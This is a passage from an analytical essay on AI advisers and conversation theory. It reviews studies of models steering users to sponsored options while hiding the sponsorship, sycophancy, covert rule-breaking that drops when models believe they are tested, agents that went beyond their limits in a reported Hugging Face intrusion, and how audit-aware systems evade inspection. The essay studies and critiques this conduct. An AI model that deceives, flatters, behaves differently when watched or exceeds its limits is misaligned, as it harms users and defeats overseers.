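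The insurance program used the same technique when it recommended the premium policy without making any false statements. Most of these replies would pass a check for false statements.

The models did worst when the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender in 71 per cent of cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with two older OpenAI models and counted all 200 replies as promoting a lender. This count included any reply that contained certain keywords, even the few that mentioned a lender to warn against it.

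### Did the models know which flight was better?

Wu and colleagues also told the models whose interests to serve. The flights and the user stayed the same, but most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only for the customer, and more often when told to act only for the company. These models could therefore distinguish the flight that served the customer from the one that served the company.

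GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini are exceptions. Their rates mostly went up whichever side they were told to serve, often to more than 90 per cent, even when they were told to consider only the customer. Neither ignorance about the flights nor a tendency to favour whoever wrote the last instruction explains this. These two models, at least, mishandled the instruction itself, perhaps because any mention of competing interests drew more attention to the sponsors.

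Maier and colleagues found a simpler way to change the advice, which was to have the user first ask for a neutral comparison table. In the flight test, this cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in ten openly available models and from 53 per cent to zero in the two OpenAI models. The request added no facts about the flights or the traveller's needs. It did make the task clearer, since someone who asks for help getting to Mumbai hasn't asked for the cheapest ticket. But it takes little understanding to see that few travellers would want to pay double for a comparable flight.

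Rates like these depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Usually a second language model judges the replies. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the judge reached its text limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 per cent instead of roughly 65. In another case, the judge was given the models' private reasoning as well as their replies, and it counted the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original study. The models had mentioned the sponsors in their reasoning but not in their replies, though a model may also copy a phrase from its instructions without using it.

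### What buyers noticed

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice this kind of steering. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a Kindle title to receive afterwards. One book in five was "sponsored", again at random. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

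| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

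The last column scores readers by the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Most readers scored zero, the score given to anyone who noticed no bias. In the third row, only 22 per cent reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books. The labels in the fourth row didn't significantly reduce the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, so it isn't enough for a buyer to know that the seller has an interest.

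It is less clear how much the readers lost. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, whereas the sponsored option in the flight experiments was worse by design. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and about as many kept it after talking to the persuasive chatbot as after using the search page. The share who wanted to keep their book was about 5 percentage points lower once they learned which books the shop had promoted.

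All these tests took place in simulated shops. *TourMart* (2026) reports that there is no public measure of how far any travel assistant in use steers people against their own interests. Companies compare versions of an assistant by how many customers book, but a booking counts the same whether or not the trip suits the traveller. Allouah et al. (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, add that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer a user, for example through the next step it suggests. Proving that the suggestion caused a purchase would require knowing what the user would have done without it.

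### Training that rewards approval

A language model can give one-sided advice even without a sponsor. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people often like to hear that they are right. This can lead to **sycophancy**, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. In cybernetic terms, this training feedback measures approval, which can rise while the advice gets worse.

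Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions, on average, 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the posters 51 per cent of the time.

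In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic model became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the article found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

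This experiment compares two models, so it can't show whether the participants would have been better off talking to neither. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who decided alone. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or didn't, and then decided. The system was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and slightly improved accuracy in tasks that had a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, but it didn't drive people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome,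 82 per cent expected the AI to push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the system's advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. This could also be why their results look so much better than those on quarrels. A model has information about investing that the user lacks, but all its information about the quarrel comes from one of the two parties.

The 29-point gap also helps show whether the system misunderstood its users. In each task, users leaned in different directions, and the system left out an argument more often when it went against the user's leaning. The system must therefore have been able to produce the argument and detect which way each user leaned. But it may still have misread what they wanted. Someone who says "I'm leaning towards giving nothing" may want encouragement or may want to hear the other side. If asking for objections is enough to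 bring out the missing arguments, the fault lies partly in how the system interprets vague requests. If the system still leaves them out, it is putting approval ahead of an instruction it understood.

Studies conflict on whether users want to be flattered. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 user study, may reconcile these results. Its participants rated an "objective" assistant lower than an ordinary one on trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41), but the ordinary assistant's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of two openly sycophantic ones. So users may rate a model lower for flattering them less than they are used to, but not higher for flattering them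 more. In that case, a company that goes by ratings has little reason to make its models more sycophantic and even less to make them honest. Warning users may not help much either. The main finding of a 2026 paper is its title, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

### Breaking rules in secret

In the experiments so far, the competing aim came from a company's instructions or people's ratings. It is harder to explain why a system breaks rules when nobody has asked it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for **covert actions**, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, in more than 180 test environments. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases.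 After the researchers trained it to reason from a written set of principles against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

This is a large drop, but part of it may come from **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and they did so more after the training. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions became rarer if the models believed they were being tested and more common if they didn't.

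If a model follows a rule more often when it expects to be checked, it probably understands the rule, just as a driver who slows down only for speed cameras evidently knows the speed limit. Ignorance is then a poor explanation for the times it breaks the rule, but carelessness might explain them, because expecting a test could simply make the model more careful. One could check this by telling the model to reread its instructions, without hinting at a test. If covert actions fell as much as they do when the model expects a test, carelessness would explain most of them.

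### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio (2026) writes that the agents were pursuing a narrow benchmark objective. To reach it, they chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended limits before human monitors stepped in.

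The agents seem to have understood the part of the task that counted towards the score, but it is less clear how they understood its limits. An agent can enter a system it knows is off limits, or it can lose track of the limit over a long task. The agents' written reasoning could help distinguish these cases, especially if it mentions the limit before they crossed it. Signs that they hid their actions from their supervisors would also be evidence against a misunderstanding. Another test would be a similar exercise in which the instructions repeat the limit at every step. If the agents then stay within it, they had probably lost track of it the first time.

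### The case that language models have no goals

Fenoglio would object to this way of asking the question. He argues that a language model has no goals, so it can't have one that differs from ours.

His argument draws on four thinkers. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that words have meaning within shared practices, in which people can challenge and correct each other, and from Luhmann the view that the receiver completes a communication by understanding it. The sociologist Elena Esposito concluded from Luhmann's view that an algorithm's output can play a part in communication even if the algorithm understands nothing. The fourth thinker, the philosopher Robert Brandom, holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment. If I tell you that the shop is open, you may ask how I know, and you may blame me if you walk there for nothing. People keep track of what others have committed themselves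 to and whether they were entitled to those commitments.

Fenoglio holds that a model produces sentences without taking part in this practice. It makes no commitments and bears no consequences when it is wrong. If it outputs that a shop is open and the shop is shut, for example, it has not broken its word. Only people decide whether its output is correct and answer for what comes of it.

Fenoglio applies this to goals as well. He thinks the relevant kind of agency requires accountability, so a model that pursues a target is carrying out a task people have delegated to it. He describes what others call misalignment as a mismatch between the model's output and people's expectations, since the system has "no goals to diverge from". He doesn't deny that models exploit badly designed rewards or fail in unfamiliar situations. He compares these faults to metal fatigue, which is a real danger in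 aircraft even though aircraft have no goals. He therefore regards alignment as a kind of quality control that depends on institutions as much as on engineering.

Fenoglio describes the Hugging Face incident as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". People chose the objective, configured the permissions and set the boundaries. The agents then pursued the objective faster than anyone could follow. He considers this a failure of containment and holds that responsibility stayed with people throughout.

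More capable models would not change his mind. Some experiments suggest that models can report on their own internal states to a limited extent, but he replies that even an accurate report is not a commitment anyone can hold the model to. His criterion concerns a participant's position in a human practice, and he says no behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

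Much of this is persuasive, especially Fenoglio's argument about blame. In the flight experiments, the travel company asked for the sponsored flights, so a traveller who paid double should complain to the company. Von Foerster criticised organisations in which everyone can say that they only did as they were told, and a company that says "the model did it" is making a similar excuse. Fenoglio also warns that people who look for bad intentions inside the machine will neglect the institutions that are supposed to supervise it.

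But his criterion can't help anyone predict what a system will do. Two agents can be equally unaccountable in his sense, yet one stops when it finds a door locked and the other looks for a window. Whoever is in charge of them needs a way to describe this difference before deciding what precautions to take.

### Goals in the behavioural sense

Cybernetics has used "goal" in a behavioural sense since the 1940s. In this sense, a system has a goal if it keeps bringing about the same result under different conditions and changes what it does when something gets in the way. A thermostat therefore has a goal, although it has no wishes and nobody can hold it responsible. Two systems can also have conflicting goals without taking part in any human practice, as the heater and the cooler do.

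Fenoglio himself uses "goal" in this sense when he writes that the system at Hugging Face "optimized the goal it was given". He would add that the goal belonged to the people who gave it. But those people wanted to measure the agents' skills, and they didn't want an attack on another company. Whoever the goal belonged to, the agents worked towards something different from what their developers wanted.

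Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, makes a similar distinction for conversation. A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but a computer that multiplies two numbers does multiply them. Denis thinks conversation is more like multiplication, because the user and the model actually influence each other: the model's reply depends on what the user wrote and affects what she writes next. He calls this interactional reciprocity and separates it from normative reciprocity, in which both sides answer for what they have said. He accepts that normative reciprocity may be missing. One can treat goals the same way, because a customer who follows biased advice pays real money whether or not the adviser can answer for it.

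Even in the behavioural sense, it is doubtful how far the models in the flight experiments had a goal of their own. Wu and colleagues tried to estimate what the models' recommendations depended on. They varied the user's wealth *w* and the commission rate *r*, and fitted this formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight and *c*ₙ the price of the other. The parameter *α* is a general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, *β* is the weight on the user's money, and *γ* is the weight on the company's commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, *β* was 2.57 and *γ* only 0.01. Most models responded to the user's costs, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission.

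The hypothetical insurance program would have a large *γ*, because it works to raise its operator's income. A model that is as likely to recommend the sponsored flight for a commission of 1 per cent as for 20 is simply following a suggestion from the company, and it mostly stops when the user asks for a table. This is weak goal pursuit, like that of a thermostat that stopped regulating the temperature as soon as someone asked.

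Some of the estimates are also unusable. One version of Grok-3 had an estimated *γ* of 229, though it recommended the sponsored flight almost every time. When a model nearly always makes the same choice, the data can't show what the choice depends on, just as a steady temperature doesn't show how each heater is set.

The Hugging Face agents look more like the thermostat, since they got around barriers meant to stop them. But that was one incident, and people had set the score the agents were working towards. Researchers still disagree about whether any current system pursues an aim that nobody gave it and keeps that aim across tasks. To find out, they would have to obstruct a system in many different situations and see which outcome it keeps pursuing. Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't.

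## What would have to be added to conversation theory?

Whether or not language models have goals of their own, conversation theory can't explain why the insurance program recommends the premium policy to a customer it understands. To do so, the theory would need at least four additions:

1. What each participant prefers. The operator earns €84 from the premium policy and €48 from the standard one, while the customer would rather keep the extra €180 a year.
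2. What each participant believes about the other's preferences. She may think the operator earns a flat fee. Bennett's hypergames allow for this kind of mistake.
3. The options to deceive and to leave. Glanville made honesty a condition of conversation, so his account stops where a lie begins. Being able to leave limits what the other side can demand. If she can buy the standard policy elsewhere for €260, this operator can't charge her €300 for it.
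4. Some way to check what the other participant claims. The customer, for example, can't look into the claims database.

The list is a construction from the work of these writers and of the economists who studied cheap talk, not an existing theory.

Her beliefs about how the operator earns money affect what she can learn from a message, even if its meaning stays the same. Suppose half of all insurance programs earn their operators a flat fee and half earn them a commission. The flat-fee programs recommend the premium policy only to the one customer in ten who keeps breaking things, while the commission programs recommend it to everyone. Out of 200 customers, 10 get this recommendation from a flat-fee program and 100 from a commission program. So if she gets it, the chance that her program earns a commission is 100/110, or 91 per cent. Teachback about the policy wouldn't change that figure.

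Linguists have already built some of this. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) argues that models that assume strong cooperation don't fit cross-examination or political debate, and proposes a game-theoretic framework for both cooperative and uncooperative conversation. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it, and the paper calls it "safe" if the listener can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. Suppose the customer asks whether the operator earns more on the premium policy, and the program replies that it always looks for the right fit. The reply suggests "no", but this implicature isn't safe, because the operator can later point out that the program never said so. Lascarides's *Invited Talk* describes a logic that links such public commitments to the speakers' private beliefs, desires and intentions.

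*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on this work, argues that linguistic cooperation is essential even when the participants' other preferences conflict. Some cooperation remains even here, since the program's evasive reply would not mislead her if she didn't take it as an answer to her question.

Several proposals for dealing with AI systems include one or more of the four additions. These proposals differ in how much the person has to trust the machine.

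### Assistance games

Assistance games require the most trust. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and the machine learns this from what the person does. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that the model implicitly assumes the person and the machine have the same prior beliefs.

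The shared reward gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a program can upgrade the customer from the standard to the premium policy. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this would leave her €60 a year better off and a 60 per cent chance that it would leave her €100 worse off. She knows which is true. On average, its options are worth:

| The program's choice | To the customer | To an operator on commission |
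|---|---|---|
| Upgrade without asking | −€36 | €36 |
| Ask, and upgrade only if she agrees | €24 | €14.40 |
| Leave her on the standard policy | €0 | €0 |

A program that shares the user's reward asks her what she needs, while one rewarded by the commission upgrades her without asking, although it is just as uncertain about her needs. Assistance games are a sensible design for a developer who can choose the machine's reward and wants to serve the user. They don't help a user facing a machine with a different reward, because they assume that the machine is already rewarded for meeting her goal.

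### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long people and AI systems need to coordinate once the systems are proficient enough to collaborate. He treats alignment as reaching agreement, which seems close to Pask. *N* agents, some human and some artificial, discuss *M* tasks. Each task has *D* possible states, and a function *f* gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different probabilities for the states and different private information. They announce what score they expect and update their beliefs after hearing from the others. They have reached agreement when, with a probability above 1 − *δ*, every pair of agents *i* and *k* satisfies

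|E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ *ε*

for every task. In the insurance case, the states could be the things that might go wrong in the flat next year, and *f* could measure how well the standard policy would protect the customer. If she expects 0.7 and the program 0.9, they keep exchanging estimates until the gap is at most, say, 0.05.

Nayebi proves limits on how much communication this takes. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

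- In the worst case, any method needs at least *MN*² log(1/*ε*) bits.
- Rational agents with unlimited computing power need at most *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages.

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Lowering *ε* from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all values.

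With limited computing power, the time his method may take grows exponentially with *D*. In one example, two agents discuss a single task, start from the same beliefs and accept an *ε* and *δ* of one half, yet the upper bound on this time still exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to only one method, so it doesn't show that real agents would need that long. But he also constructs a case in which two agents disagree only about something very rare, and methods that rely on sampling need exponentially many samples to find it.

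Nayebi assumes the agents report honestly. He calls his model a best case, with rational agents, perfect message delivery and no outside adversary, and argues that "strategic misreporting" can only make agreement harder. He also shows that the upper limit stays the same if agents report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a customer might be able to believe no more than three such grades. A long series of honest rough reports can add up to a precise figure, but a biased seller has a reason to slant each report.

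Agreement in his sense is also about estimates. The program and the customer might agree to within 0.01 that the standard policy scores 0.9 for her and the premium policy 0.6. The program could still recommend the premium policy, because *f* doesn't include the commission. They would agree on goals only if both also acted to raise *f*.

### A critic that checks each statement

A critic doesn't need the speaker to be honest, as long as it has something to compare the statements with. Battle (2023), in *Conversation Theory for Design Agents*, built one for a language model on Pask's principles. The test used a place setting. The knife is in front of the spoon, the spoon is on the left of the glass, and the glass is behind the dish. Where is the knife in relation to the dish? A sketch settles it:

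| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Back** | Spoon | Glass |
| **Front** | Knife | Dish |

The knife is on the left of the dish, but GPT-3.5 usually got this wrong. Battle's critic is a simple program that picks out statements about pairs of objects and builds a grid like this one. It then checks the model's replies for contradictions, such as "the knife is in front of the dish", and for omissions, where the model mentions two objects without stating a relationship that the critic can read off the grid. The critic adds the correct statement to the conversation, and the model answers again. In all of Battle's trials, the answer was right by the second turn.

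This is less impressive than it sounds, because the critic had already worked out the answer. Battle writes that in one exchange the model "simply parrots the feedback". Pask designed teachback to rule out this kind of repetition. The trials show that the combined system is reliable when the critic has a correct grid and the model accepts corrections.

Such a critic would catch some deceit, because it would treat a lie that contradicts the grid like any other mistake. Suppose it had a table of the insurance policies, their prices and the customer's savings. If the program falsely stated that the standard policy excludes burst pipes, the critic would flag the error. It could also add the price if the program left it out, as some models did in the flight-booking experiments.

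But the program can steer her without contradicting the table, for example by telling her that "every cracked screen reduces your savings," which is true. The critic would not mention the commission unless someone had put it in the table, and it looks for missing relationships only between things the program has mentioned. A program that learned from its sales could stop mentioning her savings, or accept each correction and still recommend the premium policy. And if the operator fills in the table, she is relying on the operator again.

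In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose that the person and the AI system state much more, including their purposes, assumptions, evidence and expected consequences. The person can then reject one assumption or source instead of the whole answer. They note that disagreements over a system's results are often about values rather than facts. As in *Alignment Games*, though, the system describes its own purpose and could leave out a commission.

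### Rival advisers

A second adviser can help even if it is as biased as the first, provided that it is biased in a different direction. It may also break a model monopoly, because Bråten's remedies include letting in rival sources of knowledge. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when several misaligned advisers serve a user as well as one that shares her goals. Let *u* be the value of each outcome to her and *U*₁ to *Uₖ* its value to the advisers. The main condition is that

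*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c*

differs from *u* by at most a small *ε*, for some constant *c* and weights *w* that aren't negative. Their example is a doctor who consults programs with ties to drug companies. Each program prefers better treatments but also favours its own company's drugs. If all the companies take part, these preferences cancel out in the average.

Suppose two insurers, North and South, each offer a standard policy and an adviser. Each adviser cares about the customer but adds 40 points if she buys from its own company:

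| Policy | Worth to her | Worth to North's adviser | Worth to South's adviser | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| South's | 80 | 80 | 120 | 100 |

The average is always 20 points above her own value, so the condition holds with *c* = −20. If she is about to choose North's policy by mistake, switching would raise the average, so at least one adviser, in this case South's, must gain from telling her what she has missed. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned adviser could show her the best choice, she also finds it in every equilibrium between the rivals. In another version, she tests all the advisers, keeps the best one, and does about as well as she would with an aligned adviser.

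The proofs assume that the advisers commit in advance to how they will talk. The basic version also assumes that she knows these rules and makes the best use of them, which is a demanding assumption for someone consulting two chatbots. If every adviser earns more commission when she buys the premium policy instead of the standard one, the condition fails however many advisers there are, because every weighted average favours the premium policy.

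Collina and colleagues tested the condition using 100 rewordings of a prompt as stand-ins for AI systems judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination matched the intended judgments much better than any single version did. This suggests that combining systems can reduce errors that vary from system to system, but sellers with the same incentive are likely to err in the same direction.

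Competition for the customer can help even with such sellers, unless they collude. Suppose two advisers each earn €84 a year on a premium policy and €48 on a standard one. If both keep quiet about how little the customer needs the extras, each has an even chance of selling her the premium policy, worth €42 a year on average. If one tells her the truth, it is certain to get her business and earns €48. But if the other adviser also tells the truth from the next year on, each has an even chance of selling her a standard policy, worth €24 on average. Over two years, keeping quiet earns an adviser €84 on average, while telling the truth first earns €48 + €24 = €72. The advisers can reach this arrangement without communicating, because each can see what happened to its sales the last time it was frank. Collina and colleagues also show that without competition between the advisers, their condition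 does not ensure the best outcome.

### Debates between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. In this method, the organiser creates the rivalry by making two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side that was right about half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific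 and technical topics. They had 507 participants across five conditions, two of which correspond to Rahman and colleagues' comparison:

| Experiment | Advisers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two, on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two, on opposite sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |

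A single adviser persuaded people whether it was right or wrong. When it argued against a judge who had started with the correct answer, the judge gave up that answer in about half of Rahman and colleagues' sessions. With two advisers, people improved in both experiments. The gain of 16 points in the last row probably overstates the method's benefit, because that group began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended less than 8 points above it. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

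A customer who lets a smaller AI system follow the debate for her can't count on these gains. Without any instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also mention an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

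In both studies the debaters were copies of one model, and the researchers told them to disagree. The two debaters may therefore count as only one model in Bråten's sense. If the model doesn't know that customers like her claim only about €80 a year for small accidents, neither copy will bring it up. The results also can't show what two advisers would do if both gained from the same mistake and nobody had assigned them sides.

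### Evidence that an adviser can withhold but not forge

The customer doesn't need a second adviser if the first one has evidence that it can't fake. Suppose operators' contracts with insurers pay a commission of 0, 5, 10 or 20 per cent, and each rate is equally common. Customers trust an assistant less when they think its operator's commission is higher. The assistant can show its operator's contract or withhold it, but can't alter it.

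1. If no assistant showed a contract, customers would assume the average commission, 8.75 per cent. Assistants on 0 or 5 per cent would do better by showing theirs.
2. Silence would then come only from assistants on 10 or 20 per cent, so customers would assume 15. The assistant on 10 per cent would now show its contract too.
3. Only the assistant on 20 per cent is left, and its silence tells customers what it earns.

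The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this reasoning in 1981. It is attractive here because the customer learns about the operator's interests from the assistant, even though the assistant would do better if the customer didn't know them. But the reasoning fails if some assistants are silent because they aren't allowed to disclose. Suppose a fifth of the operators at each level have signed a confidentiality clause. A customer who reasons correctly then expects a silent assistant to earn 14.4 per cent on average, so the one that earns 20 per cent gains by staying silent too.

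It also fails if customers don't notice that something is missing. When a chatbot steered readers towards sponsored books, most reported no bias. An assistant can show a customer three favourable reports and withhold the other forty, and she won't notice unless she knows how many there are. A language model can also write a convincing contract in seconds, so she would have to get the document from the insurer or a public register.

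### Audits

An audit doesn't depend on what the assistant chooses to show. Suppose an inspector checks a share *p* of all conversations and fines the operator for each misleading one. If misleading a customer earns €30 and the penalty is €400, honesty pays when

*p* × 400 > 30

so *p* has to be above 7.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the operator still gains €30 − €20 = €10 for every customer the program misleads. At 10 per cent, it loses €10. The customer doesn't have to trust the program at all, but she does have to trust the inspector.

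This assumes that the inspector recognises every misleading conversation. If he recognises only half of them, *p* has to be above 15 per cent. The flight-booking experiments suggest that he may recognise far fewer if he looks only for false statements.

The sum changes further if the program can recognise when it is being audited, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose the inspector reads along in 10 out of 100 conversations, and the program can tell in nine of them, perhaps from a small difference in the format of its input. It behaves well in those nine and misleads the other 91 customers. The operator earns 91 × €30 = €2,730 and pays a single €400 penalty for the one audit the program missed. To make honesty more profitable, the inspector would have to read along in about 45 per cent of conversations. If the program could always tell, he would have to read along in all of them.

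He could instead pick conversations at random after they have ended, so there is nothing to recognise while they take place. This works if the records are complete and the harm is small enough to put right afterwards. A customer can get a refund for an insurance policy, for example, but some actions can't be undone.

The operator pays the €400 fine, which affects the program only if its feedback includes the fine. If the program gives a euro of fines a tenth of the weight of a euro of commission, *p* has to be above 75 per cent to deter it. If it gives fines no weight, even checking every conversation won't change what it does. Many of the models in the flight-booking experiments didn't respond consistently to the size of the commission, so they may not respond to the size of a fine either. The operator can still replace the program, which is a good reason to fine the operator. But a €400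 fine won't deter an operator that can make €5,000 from a single act, even if the inspector always catches it.

Rare harms are also hard to find through random checks. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a ruinous recommendation and the inspector checks a random 7.5 per cent of all conversations, he will see about one such case for every 133,000 conversations held. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. An insurance inspector could do this by reading every conversation in which a customer mentions debts.

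### Is this just game theory?

A game theorist could object that the extended theory is game theory with some of Pask's vocabulary. Preferences, beliefs about other players, the choice to lie or leave, and rules about what players can verify are standard parts of a game of incomplete information. The calculations about contracts and audits don't need Pask's ideas of a concept or teachback. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* calls game theory "the tool of choice" for studying cooperation and partial conflict in conversation, because it can draw fine distinctions between people's preferences. Asher, Paul and Venant (2016), in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, think that conversations in which speakers can't assume common interests are a promising starting point for a general model. The game theorist could argue for starting there and leaving Pask out.

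The sums in the objection are correct, but they all begin with a fixed list of options and preferences, which game theorists usually specify before the players move. A conversation can change both. As the customer works out what she means by "fully covered", she may learn to distinguish losses she couldn't afford from losses that would only annoy her. She may then think of putting €180 a year into savings, an option outside the policies on offer.

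A game theorist can add this option to the table and assign a probability that she will think of it. This is easy once he has seen the conversation, but to do it beforehand he would have to list every concept that she and the program might develop together. Pask's theory describes how participants develop such concepts but doesn't predict which ones they will develop.

An experiment could test whether Pask's part of the theory is needed. Two groups of customers would get the same policies, prices and facts. One group would read them, and the other would explain them back until they passed teachback. If both groups made the same choices, a table of options and payoffs would be enough to predict what people buy. If the second group more often found options that weren't in the table, the table would be leaving out something important.

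Changing preferences also make it harder to say what counts as misleading someone. Suppose the customer first prefers the standard policy. After twenty minutes with the program, she sees every repair bill as a threat to her savings and wants the premium policy. She and the operator now want the same outcome. An inspector would have to decide which of her preferences to use before imposing the €400 fine, because the program led her to a worse choice by her earlier preferences but a better one by her later preferences.

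It would help him to have a record of her preferences before and after the conversation, and of who proposed each change. He could also ask whether she still wants the policy once she knows about the commission, much as the researchers did with readers who had chosen sponsored books.
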